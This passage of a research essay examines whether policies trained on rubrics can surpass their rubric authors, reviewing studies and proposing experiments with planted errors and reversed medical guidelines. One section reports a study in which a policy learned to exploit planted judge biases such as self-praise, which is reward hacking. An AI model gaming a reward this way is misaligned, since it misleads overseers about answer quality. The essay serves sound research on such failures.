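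*RubricArmor* (2026) presents a method for improving models that write rubrics. It used several competing methods to write rubrics for 2,000 real user queries, then trained three policies on those rubrics. Rubrics from every method improved the policies, and those from the paper's own method gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. The source of the rubrics clearly matters, but these results also do not show whether a policy can become better than that source.

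Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how much of an expert's judgement a rubric passes on in "fuzzy" tasks, which have no objective check. They ultimately want to learn how to supervise models up to and beyond the level of human experts. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for the human expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the stand-in.

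Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of each gain training recovered when a copy of the smaller model did the grading instead, with or without the expert's help.

| What guided the smaller model's grading | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| A plain grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric the expert wrote | up to 35% | about 35% |
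| Fine-tuning on the expert's written feedback | 80% to 100% | 100% |

Using a far stronger rubric author helped with the stories but made no difference to the plans. Revising the rubric during training hardly helped after the first round. Ye and Benton suspect that once a policy has trained against a grader, changing the grader's prompt does less and less to correct the grader's judgement. Fine-tuning on the same expert's feedback recovered much more, so the limit here was the rubric or the grader applying it, not the expert's knowledge.

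This result is evidence that a policy does not track its rubric authors one for one, but the policy here fell short of them. The experiment could not have shown a policy surpassing them, because the expert was the stronger model throughout and also gave the final scores. The rubrics were general guides for a whole task, and separate rubrics for each story prompt produced almost no gain. Each method had only one or two runs.

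### A planted mistake

First-aid guides recommend leaning forward during a nosebleed so that blood doesn't run down the throat, but folk advice is to tilt the head back. Most language models have been trained on both, so the folk advice is a good mistake to plant in a rubric.

Researchers could collect a few thousand first-aid questions with sound rubrics, then add the incorrect criterion "advises tilting the head back" to half of the rubrics for nosebleed questions. They would record how often the base policy gives that advice, train one policy with the added criterion and one without it, and compare the two on new questions. Varying the criterion's weight would also test the earlier worked example in which better answers fail one item.

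Under either reading, the policy will learn the mistake and probably repeat it for nosebleeds whose rubrics were sound, because it has learned a rule about nosebleeds. The readings make different predictions about other subjects. For example, folk advice for a burn is to put butter on it, and no rubric in the experiment would mention butter. If the policy trained with the planted criterion recommended butter more often than the policy trained without it, it would have learned to answer like a conventional author, which only the target reading predicts.

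Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in the judge. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer has a chosen surface feature. The features were particular words, a fixed layout, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with one feature at a time on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Because they also recorded the reward without the bonus, they could see when the model began to exploit the bonus.

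The policy did so in six of the eight combinations. The odds ratio in the table compares answers from the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means answers with the feature tended to do the task well, and a value below 1 means they tended to do it badly.

| Feature the judge favoured | Task | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
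| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed layout | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |

The policy first learned the features that went with good answers. If the same is true of criteria, a conventional mistake would be especially easy to learn, because answers that contain it are often sound in other ways. The policy never exploited the blessings on VerInstruct or the fixed layout on HealthBench, and Wang and colleagues suggest it produced them too rarely to discover the bonus.

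Exploiting a planted bias also left the policy less capable than training without one. Without a planted bias, training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 44.4 with a bias toward particular words and to 43.2 with a bias toward blessings, and it fell to 36.1 with a bias toward self-praise. But a preference for blessings is not a false belief about medicine, and the bonus applied to every training prompt, so there were no unaffected prompts for testing whether the effect spread.

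Other experiments have planted errors that are more like wrong criteria. According to Gupta and Joshi, one group reversed the criteria in its rubrics before training policies on them, and the score fell from 23.4 to 2.9. Rubrics with missing criteria did much less harm. Another group trained a model on mathematics with some reference answers replaced by wrong ones taken from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A mistake planted in a few rubrics may therefore have little effect on the average score, so the researchers would have to count how often the model makes that mistake.

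The judge is again the main confound. If it has learned the right treatment for a nosebleed, it may not give credit for tilting the head back, and the planted criterion would then seem harmless. The researchers would have to check the judge's verdicts on that criterion by hand.

### Guidelines that medicine has reversed

Planting a mistake in a rubric shows how much damage one bad criterion does, but not how often honest experts write one. Old medical guidelines can help estimate that, because their authors were competent and some of their advice turned out to be wrong.

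In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy to keep peanuts out of the child's diet until age three. In the LEAP trial, published by George Du Toit and colleagues in 2015, high-risk infants either avoided peanut or ate it regularly until age five. Among those whose skin tests showed no peanut sensitivity at the start, 13.7% of the avoiders and 1.9% of the eaters developed the allergy. Since 2017, American guidelines have recommended early introduction, with a medical assessment first for infants at the highest risk.

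For a parent's question about a baby with severe eczema, a rubric based on the 2000 advice might require the answer to recommend keeping peanut out of the diet until age three, describe the signs of an allergic reaction that need emergency care, and suggest introducing new foods one at a time. A current model would fail the first criterion and could easily meet the other two. Researchers would first confirm that the model recommends introducing peanut early, then train it on such rubrics and count how often it still does.

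One reversal would prove little, since the policy might treat peanuts as a special case. In "A Decade of Reversal" (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues identified 146 medical practices that articles in a single journal had contradicted over ten years. Using several dozen of these, the researchers could count the criteria that state the outdated advice and those that concern the surrounding care. They could also test the policy on reversed practices that none of the rubrics mention.

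If the necessary-condition reading is right, the policy should stop giving current advice only where a criterion demands the old advice. If the target reading is right, it should start to answer more generally like a doctor in 2000. The researchers should also ask the trained policy what the LEAP trial found. If it could still state the result but no longer used it in its advice, the training would have suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

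The main confound is hindsight. Anyone who writes the rubrics today knows the findings that came after the old guideline, and any current model has been trained on text that includes those findings. The safest method is to take each criterion from the text of the old guideline and have a second person check that it contains nothing newer. The judge also has to apply the old criteria literally.

Of the five designs, only this one directly tests the recognition bar, because experts writing rubrics in 2000 would have marked the current advice as a mistake. But the policy learned that advice from people who had read the trial. If it kept the advice, the result would show that an outdated rubric need not suppress better knowledge, but not whether a policy can discover something that no expert yet accepts.

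### Ranking the answers that pass

A rubric can't rank answers that meet all its criteria, so the fifth design uses specialists who know more than the rubric authors. The researchers sample many answers to each prompt from the model before and after training, and keep those that meet every criterion. The specialists then rank these answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them. When an answer can be checked against a measurable result, as with a forecast or a diagnosis that later tests confirmed, that result can replace the specialists' ranking.

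In the first worked example, a quarter of the passing answers were better than the rubric authors' own, before and after training. If the specialists instead found a drop from 25% to 10%, training would have narrowed the passing answers towards the conventional one. About 100 passing answers from each policy would be enough to detect a drop of that size.

The ranking should also include answers that miss exactly one criterion. If a rubric rejects better answers, as the amlodipine item does, comparing only the passing answers would not reveal the loss. Under the target reading, specialists would rank many of these near misses above the passing answers, and the near misses would become rarer with training.

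Passing answers can be scarce. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on prompts with an average of about seven expert-curated criteria. Before training, 21 of its 81 validation answers met every criterion, and 30 did afterwards. The additional passes probably came from harder prompts, so a fair comparison would use only prompts on which the policy produced a passing answer both before and after training. The answers also became a third shorter, which could let a reader guess which ones came from the trained policy. Matching the answers for length would help keep the ranking blind.

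Language models are a poor substitute for the specialists. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two model judges compared science answers from a trained policy and its base policy without seeing a rubric. One preferred the base policy in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. The machine learning experts in the study by Goel and colleagues compared whole research plans blind, but the plans were not limited to those that met every criterion.

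The human ranking also needs checking. Leike suggests tampering, which means deliberately adding a flaw to an answer so that the better version is known in advance. Here the flaw would have to be one that no rubric criterion covers. If specialists failed to spot it, their ranking of the original answers could not be trusted either. Leike cautions that it is hard to make such flaws look natural.

### Results that should change minds

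Someone who holds the target reading should give it up, at least for the single-author bar, if authors who know less than the policy can still improve it with a judge that knows no more than they do. In the invented figures, authors who score 40% would have to train a policy from 60% to 66% or more. A defender could reply that the known answers come from subjects where the authors' mistakes are scattered, and that a shared convention would do more harm. The reversed guidelines would test that reply, because everyone who followed them made the same mistake.

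Someone who holds the necessary-condition reading should give it up if the same policy fell to 40% under the weakest authors' rubrics and 55% under the next group's, and the result held with an accurate judge and more than one way of combining the criteria. An increase in advice to put butter on burns would be nearly as strong evidence against that reading, since no criterion asked for it, and so would a ranking in which specialists regularly preferred answers that missed a criterion.

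Either side could reasonably ask to see the result in more than one family of models, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and some of the effects they describe were much weaker in other families.

The column with a cap but no loss of earlier ability would be a problem for both readings. In that column the policy finishes at 60%, 60%, 70% and 85%, so weak authors never make it worse, but no rubric lifts it above its starting level or its authors' level, whichever is higher. The target reading would be wrong that rubrics pull a strong policy down. The main source of gains under the necessary-condition reading would also be missing, because a policy with knowledge it wasn't using should have improved even under authors who knew less than it did.
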